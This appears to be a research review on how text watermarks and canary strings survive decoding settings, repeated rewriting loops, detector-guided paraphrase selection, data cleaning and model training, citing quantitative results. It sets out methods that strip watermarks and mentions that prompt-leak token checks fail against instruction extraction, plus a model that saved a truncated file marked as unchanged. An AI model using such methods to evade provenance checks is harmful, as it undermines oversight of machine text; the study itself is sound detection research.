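Lowering the temperature, which a company might do to get more consistent answers, makes the text easier to recognise by its predictability but removes about a third of the watermark's signal. The repetition penalty pushes the model away from its most probable word, which makes the text look less like machine output but leaves the watermark about as strong.

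Measurements on prose confirm that watermarks are easier to detect at higher temperatures. Fernandez and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Gumbel-max watermark, and compared outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. In English, the median p-value was 0.015 at a temperature of 0.8, about 0.00015 at 1.0 and 7 in a billion at 1.2. Similarity in meaning to the original, on a standard measure, fell only from 0.960 to 0.946. In Russian, the signal grew even faster, but similarity fell more, from 0.908 to 0.836.

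With biased watermarks, a low temperature can increase the bias. If the software adds δ to the logits before dividing them by the temperature, a temperature of 0.5 turns a δ of 2 into an effective 4, which partly or wholly makes up for the model's reduced freedom to choose tokens. Wong and colleagues found that their trained watermark did better at low temperatures. It alters only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and a low temperature makes the model choose from those tokens more often.

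*RAID* (2024), a benchmark by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, is the best-known test of how decoding settings affect style-based detectors. It contains more than six million texts from eleven models. The models generated text by random sampling or by always choosing the most likely word, in each case with and without a repetition penalty where the model allowed one. Dugan and colleagues ran twelve detectors on these texts and found that changes in sampling and repetition penalties easily fooled them, even though many such detectors are advertised as at least 99 percent accurate.

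RAID's error rates are a poor guide to current detectors and current text, because its models date from 2019 to 2023, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But it exposed a weakness that is not limited to those models. A style-based detector learns what text looks like under particular settings, and an operator can change those settings for reasons unrelated to detection. Wong and colleagues add that such detectors become much less effective as machine writing comes closer to human writing. The settings also affect how well a watermark detector finds marked text, but not its false positive rate, which depends on how unmarked text scores under the key.

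## Experiments with repeated rewriting

A decoder or a test suite can only choose among words that the watermarked model produced, whereas a writing assistant that repeatedly revises a draft and checks the result replaces those words. If the replacements come from a model that doesn't apply the watermark, every accepted revision removes some of the evidence of the watermark. Researchers have mostly studied such loops as attacks, but ordinary editing can follow the same steps, so experiments on removal also indicate what may happen to a watermark when somebody only wants better prose.

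### Why an edit-and-check loop should lose the mark

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loop of small edits removes any watermark if two assumptions hold. The loop starts from a watermarked answer. One component suggests a small change, such as new wording for a short stretch of text, and a judge compares the edited text with the starting answer as a response to the original prompt. If the edited text is at least as good, the loop keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries another. The meaning may drift, so an edited essay may make a different argument from the original as long as it would get the same grade.

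The proof treats the loop as a random walk among good answers. It assumes that edits can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and that the walk doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. Under these assumptions, after enough steps, the chance of ending at a particular answer no longer depends on where the walk began. The watermark key influenced only the starting text, so the final text carries no information about the key, and the detector flags it no more often than unmarked text.

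The mixing time is the number of rewriting steps needed before the result barely depends on the starting text. If half of the proposed edits preserve quality, the loop needs about twice as many proposals as steps. In its simple form, the theorem covers only starting texts of at least median quality, which halves the guaranteed success rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 10 percent would then be guaranteed to miss about 45 percent of the edited texts. An extended version of the theorem raises this guarantee to nearly 90 percent if edits also connect the lower-quality answers.

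The loop needs a reliable judge and fast mixing. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a text is no harder than writing one, so a model that can write the answer should be able to grade it. On mixing, they point out that watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the loop can't change the text, but that answer couldn't have carried a watermark in the first place.

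A rewriting loop can defeat a watermark detector long before it has mixed the text completely, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a text has 200 places where either of two synonyms would do, and each place holds an equal part of the watermark's evidence. At each step, the loop picks a place at random and redraws its word without the key. The text becomes fully independent of the key only when the loop has redrawn every place, which takes about 1,180 steps on average. But if the text starts at z = 7 and the detector's threshold is 4, the average score falls to the threshold after about 112 steps.

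### The first test of the loop

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continue news articles for 200 tokens under three watermarks. A weaker model blanked out and refilled short stretches of text, a reward model compared each version with the original, and GPT-3.5 or a grammar tool corrected the remaining mistakes. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme of Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues.

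Zhang and colleagues ran the loop long enough to bring the average p-value above 0.05, so their results show that a loop can get that far, but not how many rounds an ordinary editor would need. The walk had not fully mixed, because the texts still averaged z = 1.6, whereas text independent of the key would average 0. About a quarter of the green-list signal was left. A detector with a 5 percent false positive rate has its threshold at z = 1.645, so it would still flag about half of these texts if their scores were spread evenly around the average.

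GPT-4 then compared the edited texts with the originals. An average of −1 would mean it strongly preferred the original every time, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. But slight preferences counted as zero, so this measure would miss a small, consistent loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues also had the weaker model write 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in every case. They conclude that the quality check was crucial, but this comparison removed both the check and the good draft that the loop starts from.

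### A test of both assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) questioned whether either assumption holds in practice. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles, averaging about 650 words. They tested the green list, SIR and Adaptive, a watermark that mainly marks places where the model has more freedom in word choice. They then applied seven kinds of edit, ranging in scale from single words to whole documents, and a judge approved or rejected each edit.

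To test whether the walk had mixed, the researchers gave a language model an edited text and two original answers to the same prompt, and asked which answer the text came from. If it had mixed, the model could only have guessed. A Llama model traced every sampled text correctly in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest, which gives the 100 percent in the paper's abstract. In a harder trial, with 500 sentence-level edits and pairs of closely similar original answers, Llama scored 76 percent and the strongest model scored 100 percent.

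These results show that the walks did not mix, but a text can lose its watermark long before it becomes untraceable. In one published example, 108 sentence rewrites changed most of the wording of an essay on space exploration, but a passage about NASA's Artemis programme still identified its source. A watermark detector tests word choices, so it can find no watermark in a text whose argument any reader would recognise.

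Harel-Canada and colleagues also object that good answers may fall into separate groups, with no way to get from one group to another by small edits without passing through bad answers. For example, turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would produce some very muddled stories along the way. This is a serious problem for the theorem, which requires every good answer to be reachable. It matters less for removing a watermark, because a single story can have a great many good wordings, most of them without the watermark.

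The reply makes a stronger case about the judge. Human annotators compared 795 edited texts with their originals. They preferred the original in 441 cases and the edited text in only 13, and rated the rest as ties. The best automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4, which the abstract describes as 77 percent accuracy. It was too expensive for long loops, so the removal experiments used a reward model with an F1 score of 69.8. On the annotated texts, people judged about a third of the edits this model approved to be worse than the originals.

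Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Human reviewers then evaluated up to 20 successfully edited texts from each combination of watermark and edit. The percentages below are their results, averaged over the three watermarks.

| Kind of edit | Steps | Words changed per step | Mark removed | Removed, quality kept |
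|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | 1,000 | 1.8 | 26% | 2% |
| One word in a high-entropy place | 1,000 | 1.1 | 9% | 0% |
| A six-token stretch | 250 | 8.7 | 24% | 11% |
| One sentence | 150 | 31 | 50% | 25% |
| Whole text, specialised paraphraser | 100 | 216 | 45% | 17% |
| Whole text, general model | 100 | 138 | 8% | 6% |
| One sentence, then the rest for consistency | 100 | 105 | 21% | 12% |
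| Average | | | 26% | 10% |

The averages of 26 and 10 percent give equal weight to methods with very different results. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed the mark in half of cases, while a general model that rewrote the whole text a hundred times rarely removed it. That model changed only about a fifth of the words per step, and the judge rejected more than half of its versions.

The drop from 26 to 10 percent matters to an attacker, who fails if the text gets worse. It matters less when editing erodes a watermark by accident. If the automatic judge is too lenient, a company's editing loop can remove the watermark and make the prose slightly worse, and the company may publish the result anyway. The 26 percent figure is more relevant to such a loop.

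### Five rewrites without a check

The judge in these loops limits how much of the text can change. Ameen, Islam and colleagues accepted every rewrite without a judge in *Chainwash* (2026), so their results show the effect of replacement alone. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from blanked-out text and can fill in tokens in any order. The watermark was a green-list scheme that Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues had adapted to such models in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

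The model wrote 1,605 answers of about 300 tokens each, to prompts that ranged from personal finance questions to requests for meeting summaries. Four other models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and no access to the key, then rewrote every answer five times in a row. They did this in each of five styles: paraphrased, more natural, simpler, more academic, and summarised then expanded again. This produced 160,500 rewritten texts.

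At a threshold of p < 0.05, the detector flagged 87.9 percent of the original answers. After one rewrite, it flagged 14 to 41 percent, depending on the rewriter and the style.

The abstract of *Chainwash* gives a detection rate of 4.86 percent after five rewrites, without naming the setting. In the detailed results, this figure matches the two combinations of rewriter and style, out of twenty, that came closest to complete removal. Both used Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, which paraphrased the texts in one and summarised and expanded them in the other. In each case, 83.3 percent of all texts went from flagged to unflagged, which is 94.8 percent of those flagged at the start.

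The detector flagged 78 of the 1,605 texts, a rate of 4.86 percent. At a threshold of 0.05, it would flag about 5 percent of unmarked texts by chance, or 80 texts. Five rounds of rewriting in the strongest setting therefore left the detector no better than chance, and further rewriting could not have lowered the rate much.

The average result was less extreme. Across all twenty combinations, 76.5 percent of texts went from flagged to unflagged, and at least 11 percent remained flagged. Ameen and colleagues put the average share still flagged for each rewriter in the low teens, more than twice the chance level. When Gemma was told to make the text sound more natural and conversational, at least 33 percent of texts were still flagged after five rounds. Some single rewrites left fewer texts flagged than that, so the style of rewriting can matter more than the number of rounds.

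The average share of green tokens was 37.4 percent in the original answers, compared with the 25 percent expected in unmarked text. It fell to 28.2 percent after one rewrite, 26.9 percent after three and 26.7 percent after five. The first rewrite therefore removed 74 percent of the excess over 25 percent. If each later rewrite had removed 74 percent of what remained, less than 2 percent of the original excess would have been left after three rewrites, but 15 percent remained.

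Some of this remainder may come from names, figures and fixed phrases, which a faithful rewriter has to keep every time. The average also combines settings where the watermark had almost disappeared with others where much of it survived. Rewritten text may also have slightly more than 25 percent green tokens even without a watermark, in which case less of the watermark is left than the average suggests.

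Ameen and colleagues measured how well the rewrites preserved the original meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Similarity to the original averaged above 0.92 after one rewrite and about 0.86 after five. They had no human reviewers, so it is unclear how many rewrites readers would have considered as good as the originals.

### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different things under different conditions:

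| | Zhang and colleagues | Harel-Canada and colleagues | Ameen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of edit | Short stretch | One word to whole text | Whole text |
| Length of text | 200 tokens | About 650 words | About 300 tokens |
| False positive rate | 5% | About 2% | 5% |
| Watermarks | Green list, Unigram, Kuditipudi scheme | Green list, SIR, Adaptive | Green list for diffusion models |
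| Check in the loop | Reward model and error correction | Reward model | None |
| Final quality check | GPT-4 | Human reviewers | Similarity of meaning |

**Threshold.** One of the experiments in *Sandcastles in the Storm* nearly repeats the original one. It refilled six-token stretches with the same kind of weaker model, and the average score for one watermark fell from 5.32 to 1.57. Zhang and colleagues' green-list score had fallen from 6.2 to 1.6. They treated that as successful removal because the average was below the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted each text separately, required a score of at most 1.27, and so recorded removal in only 37 percent of cases. (They label this watermark SIR in their results, but elsewhere they give 5.32 as the starting score of the green list, which is more plausible.)

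A low threshold makes a watermark look durable, because a text counts as marked until nearly all of its signal is gone. With that threshold, whole-text rewrites by a general model counted as removing this watermark in only 14 percent of cases. But its average score was below a stricter threshold of z = 4 after each of the seven kinds of edit, including those rewrites.

The human reviewers judged 15 of 20 texts from this experiment to be worse than the originals, whereas GPT-4 had found almost no loss of quality in the earlier experiment. Differences in scoring could explain much of the gap, because GPT-4's slight preferences counted as zero, while a human reviewer's slight preference for the original counted as lost quality.

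**Edit size.** Larger edits usually remove more of the watermark per step because they leave fewer runs of original tokens intact. Over 150 steps, the sentence edits changed a total of about 3,500 words in a 650-word text, assuming approved and rejected edits were similar in size. The edits to high-entropy words changed about 900 words over 1,000 steps. But a rewriter that covers the whole text may still copy most of it, so the nominal size of an edit can overstate how much text it changes.

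Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Mark My Words* (2023), an early comparison. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed the watermark at least 60 percent of the time, but Russian translation did so less than 20 percent of the time at all but one temperature setting. They had tuned the watermarks to be detectable in as few tokens as possible rather than to withstand editing.

**Text length.** Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in 2023 that rewriting weakens a watermark without removing it. A paraphrase nearly always reuses some words and phrases from the original, so it keeps a small surplus of green tokens, which becomes detectable if the text is long enough. They tested this with GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model. The AUROC was above 0.999 before the rewrite. Afterward, it was still above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token texts.

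They also asked volunteers to remove the watermark from text by rewriting it. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens of the rewritten text to detect the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If γ was 0.25, as in most of their experiments, the rewritten texts still had about 31 or 32 percent green tokens. That is more than the 28.2 percent left by a single machine rewrite in *Chainwash*, so the volunteers seem to have reused more of the original wording than a language model does.

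The number of tokens a detector needs follows from the z-score formula. If a share g of the tokens are green, the expected score reaches a threshold z at a length of

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (g − γ)²

With the average green shares from *Chainwash*, this gives the following lengths:

| | Share green | Tokens needed, z = 1.645 | Tokens needed, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4% | 33 | 195 |
| After one rewrite | 28.2% | 500 | 2,900 |
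| After five rewrites | 26.7% | 1,800 | 10,400 |

The detector would flag about half of the texts at these lengths. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that long texts stay detectable, but after five rewrites a text may need to be as long as a book chapter. The calculation assumes that the surplus is spread evenly over all texts. Extra length does not help where rewriting has removed the mark completely, as it may have done in the strongest *Chainwash* settings.

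In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the z-scores of unedited texts kept rising beyond 400 tokens, but those of edited texts levelled off. If the edited texts had kept the same share of the signal at every length, their scores would have risen too, so the editing loop must have removed a larger share from the longer texts.

Detection at a useful threshold can also be poor even when the AUROC is above 0.9. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 30 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports similar detection rates after paraphrasing for watermarks that an open model learns during training, which people who run the model themselves cannot simply switch off. Paraphrasing 200-token texts once cut the detection rate from about 82 to 25 percent for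 a learned green-list mark and from about 92 to 32 percent for the paper's own mark.

**Type of watermark.** Watermarks based on a text's meaning should survive rewriting better than those based on the exact preceding words. *DenMark* (2026), which ties the watermark to meaning, had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 after a paraphrase of the whole document in two of its tests, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 for a green-list watermark. Adaptive, a watermark that also uses the meaning of the preceding text, survived most of the edits in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, but the specialised paraphraser removed it from 45 percent of texts.

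There is less evidence on SynthID-Text, even though Google and Anthropic use versions of it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that one paraphrase left only 1 of 59 SynthID texts detectable. However, the test appears to have used weak marks, and a small change is enough to push a mark that barely passes the detection threshold below it. In the same experiment, the detector found only 30 percent of the green-list texts and 17 percent of the Unigram texts before any editing, while other studies usually find most of them.

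### Replacement with and without a preference against the mark

In all of these experiments, a watermark can disappear even if no person or model prefers unmarked text. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs of equal length and a z-score of 7, and the detection threshold is 4. In each round, a model without the watermark key rewrites one paragraph chosen at random, and a judge accepts the result. After k rounds, the expected share of original text is 0.9ᵏ, so the expected score is 7 × 0.9ᵏ. This is 4.1 after five rounds and 3.7, below the threshold, after six.

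Six routine revisions of a paragraph weaken the watermark far more than selection does, even if the judge's preferences are unrelated to it. From the same starting score of 7, choosing the best of sixteen drafts at a correlation of ρ = −0.1 lowers the average only to about 6.6.

A strict judge slows this erosion. If it rejects half of the revisions, the loop needs about twelve proposals to reach the same score. The reward model in *Sandcastles in the Storm* approved 82 percent of the edits to high-entropy words but only 36 percent of the specialised paraphraser's versions. With that paraphraser, it rejected every change for 12 percent of prompts, so those texts kept their full watermark. The process can also stop early, since an editor that finishes as soon as a check passes may make only one or two changes, whereas the attack experiments continue for a fixed number of steps.

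The judge could add some selection against a green-list watermark if it favoured edits that replace the awkward words the watermark forces in. None of the three studies measured this, which would require comparing how many green tokens the approved and rejected edits removed.

Several experiments deliberately selected against the watermark by using the detector to choose among versions. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) repeatedly paraphrased 300-token texts. After two rounds, the detector found fewer than half of the texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When the researchers picked the paraphrase with the lowest detection score, the detector found fewer than 10 percent. In their human study, 70 percent of the repeated paraphrases preserved the content well.

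In *OpenMarkX*, three rounds of paraphrasing without access to the detector lowered detection rates from 25 and 32 percent to 12 and 17 percent. Generating eight rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest detector score lowered the same rates to 0 and 3 percent. If each of the eight rewrites independently had a 32 percent chance of detection, all eight would be detectable for only about one text in 10,000. The actual rate of 3 percent suggests that some texts keep their mark however a model rewrites them.

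The loops in *Sandcastles in the Storm* show a smaller effect of the same kind. The watermark was absent at the end of 26 percent of runs and at some point during 36 percent, so someone who watched the detector and stopped at the right moment would have removed it more often. The 26 percent figure applies to an ordinary editing loop, which has no detector to watch.

### Rewrites kept by score

*What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured replacement and selection separately in programs that automatically improve an AI agent without targeting its watermark. A language model rewrites the agent's prompts or tool code, the agent plays test games with the new version, and the program keeps versions that score well. Someone who had obtained a company's leaked agent could run such a program to improve it, which would also change the company's hidden marks.

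In most of the experiments, the agent searched a simulated house for objects. Its code contained a table of likely places for each object. Where several places were about equally likely, a secret key decided their order, which an observer could later recognise from how the agent searched. Li and colleagues write the chance that a proposed rewrite costs the agent its mark as

h = r × d × A

Here r is the chance that the rewrite touches the component with the mark, d is the chance that such a rewrite drops the mark, and A is the chance that the program accepts the result. r and d describe replacement, and only A describes selection. To measure d without selection, the researchers ran the rewriting model on fixed versions of the agent and recorded what it did to the mark.

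When the program judged each rewrite on three games, the accepted rewrites dropped 29 marks, close to the 30.2 expected without selection. Selection therefore had no visible effect, and replacement explained the losses. Selection protected the mark when the program used ten games per decision. The accepted rewrites then dropped only 14% as many marks as expected, with an interval from 0 to 34%.

The program protected the mark mostly as a side effect of rejecting broken files. The table was useful to the agent, but losing it lowered the success rate by only about 5 percentage points, which is hard to detect in ten games. Of the 31 proposals that deleted the table at this setting, 18 also broke the file, which lowers the success rate much more. The program rejected those versions for their poor scores and so kept the mark. This also protected a second keyed table in the same file, even though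 that table had no measurable value to the agent.

The size of the edits affected whether the watermark survived here too. Li and colleagues placed a green-list watermark in the agent's prompt. One program rewrote the whole prompt each time, and the watermark survived in none of 12 copies. Another program edited the prompt piece by piece, and the watermark was still detectable after 21 of 24 rounds.

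The largest differences came from how the models rewrote the file. When they had to return the complete file, Llama-3.3-70B preserved 99.9 percent of the keyed order per rewrite, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b preserved 0.2 percent. The OpenAI model usually copied a few rows of the table and added a comment that the rest was unchanged, and the program saved this shortened version as the new file. In a program that accepted changes as patches, the same model preserved 96 percent.

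## Canary strings and marks in reused text

Repeated edits usually weaken a watermark gradually, whereas a canary string tends to either survive intact or disappear. If a document passes through five processing steps, and each step copies the canary intact 90 percent of the time, the string survives all five in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of cases. In the other 41 percent, an exact search finds nothing, even if only one character has changed. A watermark that loses a tenth of its signal at each step keeps roughly 59 percent of it in every copy, so a z-score of 7 falls to about 4.1, which a detector can still measure.

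A canary string is more likely to survive when many files contain it. If 20 files contain the string and go through the five steps independently, the chance that all 20 lose it is less than 1 in 50 million. But losses are often not independent, because a tool that strips comments or page headers removes the string from every file at once.

Selection also affects the two kinds of marker differently, because a key-blind selector cannot identify which words carry a watermark, whereas a canary is part of the visible text. A judge model that scores summaries for readability will probably give a lower score to one containing a meaningless run of digits. If 95 percent of drafts include the string and the judge always prefers a draft without it, best-of-16 drops the string 56 percent of the time. Selection can therefore remove a canary at the highest rate that theory allows, even if nobody is trying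 to remove it.

### Exact and approximate matching

Some detectors require an exact match. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG, which scans a chatbot's output for canary strings as a sign that someone is extracting the documents the chatbot draws on. It joins neighbouring pieces of output to catch strings split between them. But it detects a canary only if the canary's tokens appear in one unbroken run, so an extra character in the middle would make it miss the canary.

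*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, allows for small errors in copies of its canary string. Its detector first looks for the string, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces. It then compares the string with every stretch of text of the same length by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. The similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the string's length. The canary has 28 characters, so one wrong character gives a similarity of 0.96.

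If copying alters each character with a probability of 1 percent, the whole string survives unchanged 75 percent of the time, but a detector that accepts one wrong character would find it 97 percent of the time.

Tolerating more errors would cause false alarms. The first 22 characters of this canary are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, and only the last six look random. A string with the right beginning and six wrong characters at the end still has a similarity of at least 0.79, so a detector with a lower threshold would flag a model that had only guessed the format. A longer random part would allow more errors without this risk.

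### Benchmark strings and prompt-leak tokens

*BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends placing a canary string in the main public evaluation code and in every public prompt or data file. If text extraction removes the string but keeps the questions, developers' filters will miss the file, and a model trained on it will not learn to reproduce the string from it. The same could happen when a company uses a model to rewrite web pages into cleaner training text, because the model may drop an identifier that adds nothing to a question's meaning.

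No published work seems to measure how often extraction, cleaning, summarising or rephrasing removes benchmark canaries. The available evidence comes from models that reproduce the strings. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that reproduced the string from BIG-bench, a large benchmark released in 2022: GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some copies of the string must therefore have survived collection and cleaning, but the list doesn't show how many were removed.

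Reproducing the canary string does not prove that a model trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. A model that cannot reproduce it may have trained on copies of the questions that lacked the string, or may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

Even an intact string has no effect on training data unless developers know about it and act on it, as the survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. The blog post says that Google removes benchmark text by other methods instead of filtering by canary string, and argues that this misses benchmarks Google did not think to exclude. A commenter who cited direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is designed to catch benchmark questions whether or not a canary accompanies them. That is an advantage where processing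 has removed the string, although heavily reworded questions could escape both Google's method and canary filtering. *BetterBench* suggests another option, encrypting the test files and publishing the key, so that ordinary web crawlers cannot collect readable questions.

Prompt-leak tokens have a similar weakness. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, found that the token checks in two open-source tools were ineffective against deliberate attempts to extract a chatbot's instructions. Both tools put the token before the instructions, so a model can reveal the instructions without the token. A paraphrase or summary of the instructions could also omit it, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens in ordinary use.

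### Canaries in synthetic text

Privacy auditors plant invented records as canaries. They face a related problem when a company trains a model on private records and releases only text that the model wrote. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of such a canary reaches the released text.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They then used each fine-tuned model to generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original. For each original dataset, they prepared 1,000 canaries, most of them 50 words long. They selected each canary with a probability of one half and inserted 12 copies of each selected canary into the dataset before fine-tuning.

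An auditor with access to the model can check whether the model gives a canary a higher probability than comparison models do. Someone with only the synthetic text has to estimate that probability from how often pairs of words occur together. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling included canaries from excluded ones. The ordinary canaries were real reviews or articles, and the improbable ones were text with a perplexity of about 250.

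| Training data | Canary | Access to the model | Synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews | Improbable | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News | Improbable | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Models memorise improbable canaries very well but seldom write anything like them. Suppose an ordinary prompt gives a canary's first word a probability of 1 in 100,000. Even if the model reproduced the other 49 words perfectly, the canary should appear less than once in 43,296 texts. Top-p sampling, which Meeus and colleagues used, would usually exclude such an unlikely first word. As they made the canaries more improbable, up to random tokens, the audit of the model kept improving, while the audit of the text approached random guessing. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as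 from the model.

An exact search of the synthetic text for the canaries would have found almost nothing. In a later test on film reviews, an average of 4.9 four-word sequences from each 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 4.1 when it was not. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The evidence of a canary is a slight change in which words occur together, so detecting one is a statistical problem, much like detecting a watermark.

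Meeus and colleagues propose a canary that begins like ordinary text and ends with improbable text. The model is likely to write something similar to the opening, and the improbable ending helps it memorise the rest. In tests with 16 insertions and the same overall perplexity, an ordinary opening of 30 words raised the AUROC on film reviews from 0.673 to 0.760, a gain of nearly four standard errors. On news, the best opening raised it only from 0.692 to 0.716, about one standard error, and a 10-word opening lowered it to 0.646.

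There is less evidence that the combined design beats fully ordinary canaries, which scored 0.741 and 0.676. These scores are identical to those from the earlier test with 12 insertions, so the ordinary canaries may have had fewer copies in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the combined design was not the best on either dataset. On film reviews, at most 6.9 percent of its included canaries were detected, compared with 10.1 percent of ordinary ones.

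### A second model as the detector

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that a better detector recovers much more from synthetic text. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails. They made canaries by asking the same kind of model to invent plausible company emails at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. This method needs no access to the private data, unlike the design with a real opening.

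The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 synthetic emails, and the researchers trained a second model on them. They then compared how much this training had raised the probability of 3,000 canaries in the original training data and of 3,000 others that they had left out. The second model can pick up changes in topic or phrasing that are spread over thousands of emails and do not show in counts of word pairs. With ten copies of each included canary, the two audits detected these shares at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

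| Canary | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Real opening, improbable ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Invented, temperature 1.0 | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Invented, temperature 1.5 | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Invented, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Invented, temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the word-pair audit, because Mitchell and colleagues ran it without the comparison models that Meeus and colleagues had used. Even so, the results revise the earlier findings by showing that fairly improbable canaries leave traces in synthetic text, although the word-pair audit mostly misses them. Only fully random tokens remained close to undetectable.

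The most detectable canaries looked unnatural. In the published examples, emails generated at a temperature of 1.5 still read roughly like office correspondence. At 2.0 they start normally and break down into nonsense, and at 3.0 they are garbled almost from the first line. A company that filters its training data for quality would probably discard the garbled canaries, and the audit would be testing for records the model never trained on. Canaries generated at 1.5 are more likely to pass such a filter, but they are detected less often.

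Detection also depended heavily on repetition. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the second model detected at most 2.8 percent of any type. Ten copies each of 3,000 canaries made up 6.4 percent of the training data, far more than most companies would accept in a model for release.

### Watermarks in models trained on selected outputs

Watermarks can also leave traces in a model trained on watermarked text, and researchers call such watermarks radioactive. Companies that train on another model's output usually select it first, and Sander and colleagues tested radioactivity on selected output. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems without a watermark and under each of three watermarks. The researchers kept only solutions that were complete, reached the right answer and did not repeat themselves at length. They also removed problems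 that the student, a 3-billion-parameter model, could already solve, and then trained the student on the rest.

To look for the watermark, the researchers fed the training solutions to the student and recorded its most likely next token at each position. If training passed on the watermark, these predictions should score higher under the secret key than expected by chance. All three watermarks were clearly detectable. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to tokens where the model's choice was less constrained.

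Selecting for correct answers therefore doesn't prevent a watermark from reaching a trained model. The experiment doesn't show how much selection weakened the signal, because it included no student trained on unselected solutions. The filter kept 48 percent of both the unmarked solutions and those marked with SynthID-Text, and 47 percent of those marked with TextSeal, but only 40 percent of those marked with Gumbel-max. One likely reason is that Gumbel-max can make a model repeat itself in loops, which the filter rejects. When every student trained on the same number of solutions, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace, so losing more solutions to the filter had partly hidden its strength.

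The p-values are tiny because the test pooled between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each watermark. A p-value of 10⁻⁸⁴ corresponds to a z-score of about 19, which over two million tokens is an average shift of 1.4 percent of a standard deviation per token. Reaching z = 4 would take about 85,000 tokens, so the test could not detect a watermark from a single answer. The test also requires the original training texts and access to the student's predictions.

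Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, looked for the watermark in the trained models' output. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write 300-token news texts with a green-list watermark, and regenerated each text until its z-score was at least 20. They then trained three other models on these texts. The news texts these three models wrote had average z-scores of 4.7 to 7.3, or about 6 overall, and between 46 and 72 percent of them exceeded the threshold of 4. Models trained on human-written news averaged close to zero, so the signal came from the watermarked training data.

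If γ was 0.25 and the new texts were also 300 tokens long, the share of green tokens fell from at least 75 percent to about 40 percent, still well above the 25 percent expected by chance. But the starting share was unusually high because the retry loop selected for the watermark itself. The loop took about five minutes per text, which would be impractical for most providers.

When the summaries were 100 tokens long, the training texts had z-scores of only about 6, and the models trained on them had average z-scores from −0.5 to 2.0. One model's average of 1.2 is not evidence of a watermark, because the same model scored 1.1 after training on human-written summaries. Pooling many outputs could reveal a weak trace, but it would also magnify this kind of baseline error, so a tester would need to compare the result with results from models never trained on watermarked text.

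Liu and colleagues also designed marks that a model can learn more easily. For classifiers, they gave the training texts of one category a trigger, either by adding certain words or by rewriting the texts as three-line poems. The trained classifiers assigned more than 90 percent of new texts with the trigger to that category. Such marks persist because the model learns an explicit rule, but they are visible in the training data, so someone who filters a news dataset for quality could remove the poems without knowing they were a mark.

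### When the key has chosen whole passages

The test on a student model's predictions can fail if the detector's score helped choose the training text. WaterMax uses the score this way, keeping the highest-scoring version of each passage. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that WaterMax is not radioactive, because the test cannot distinguish a model that trained on the text from one that did not.

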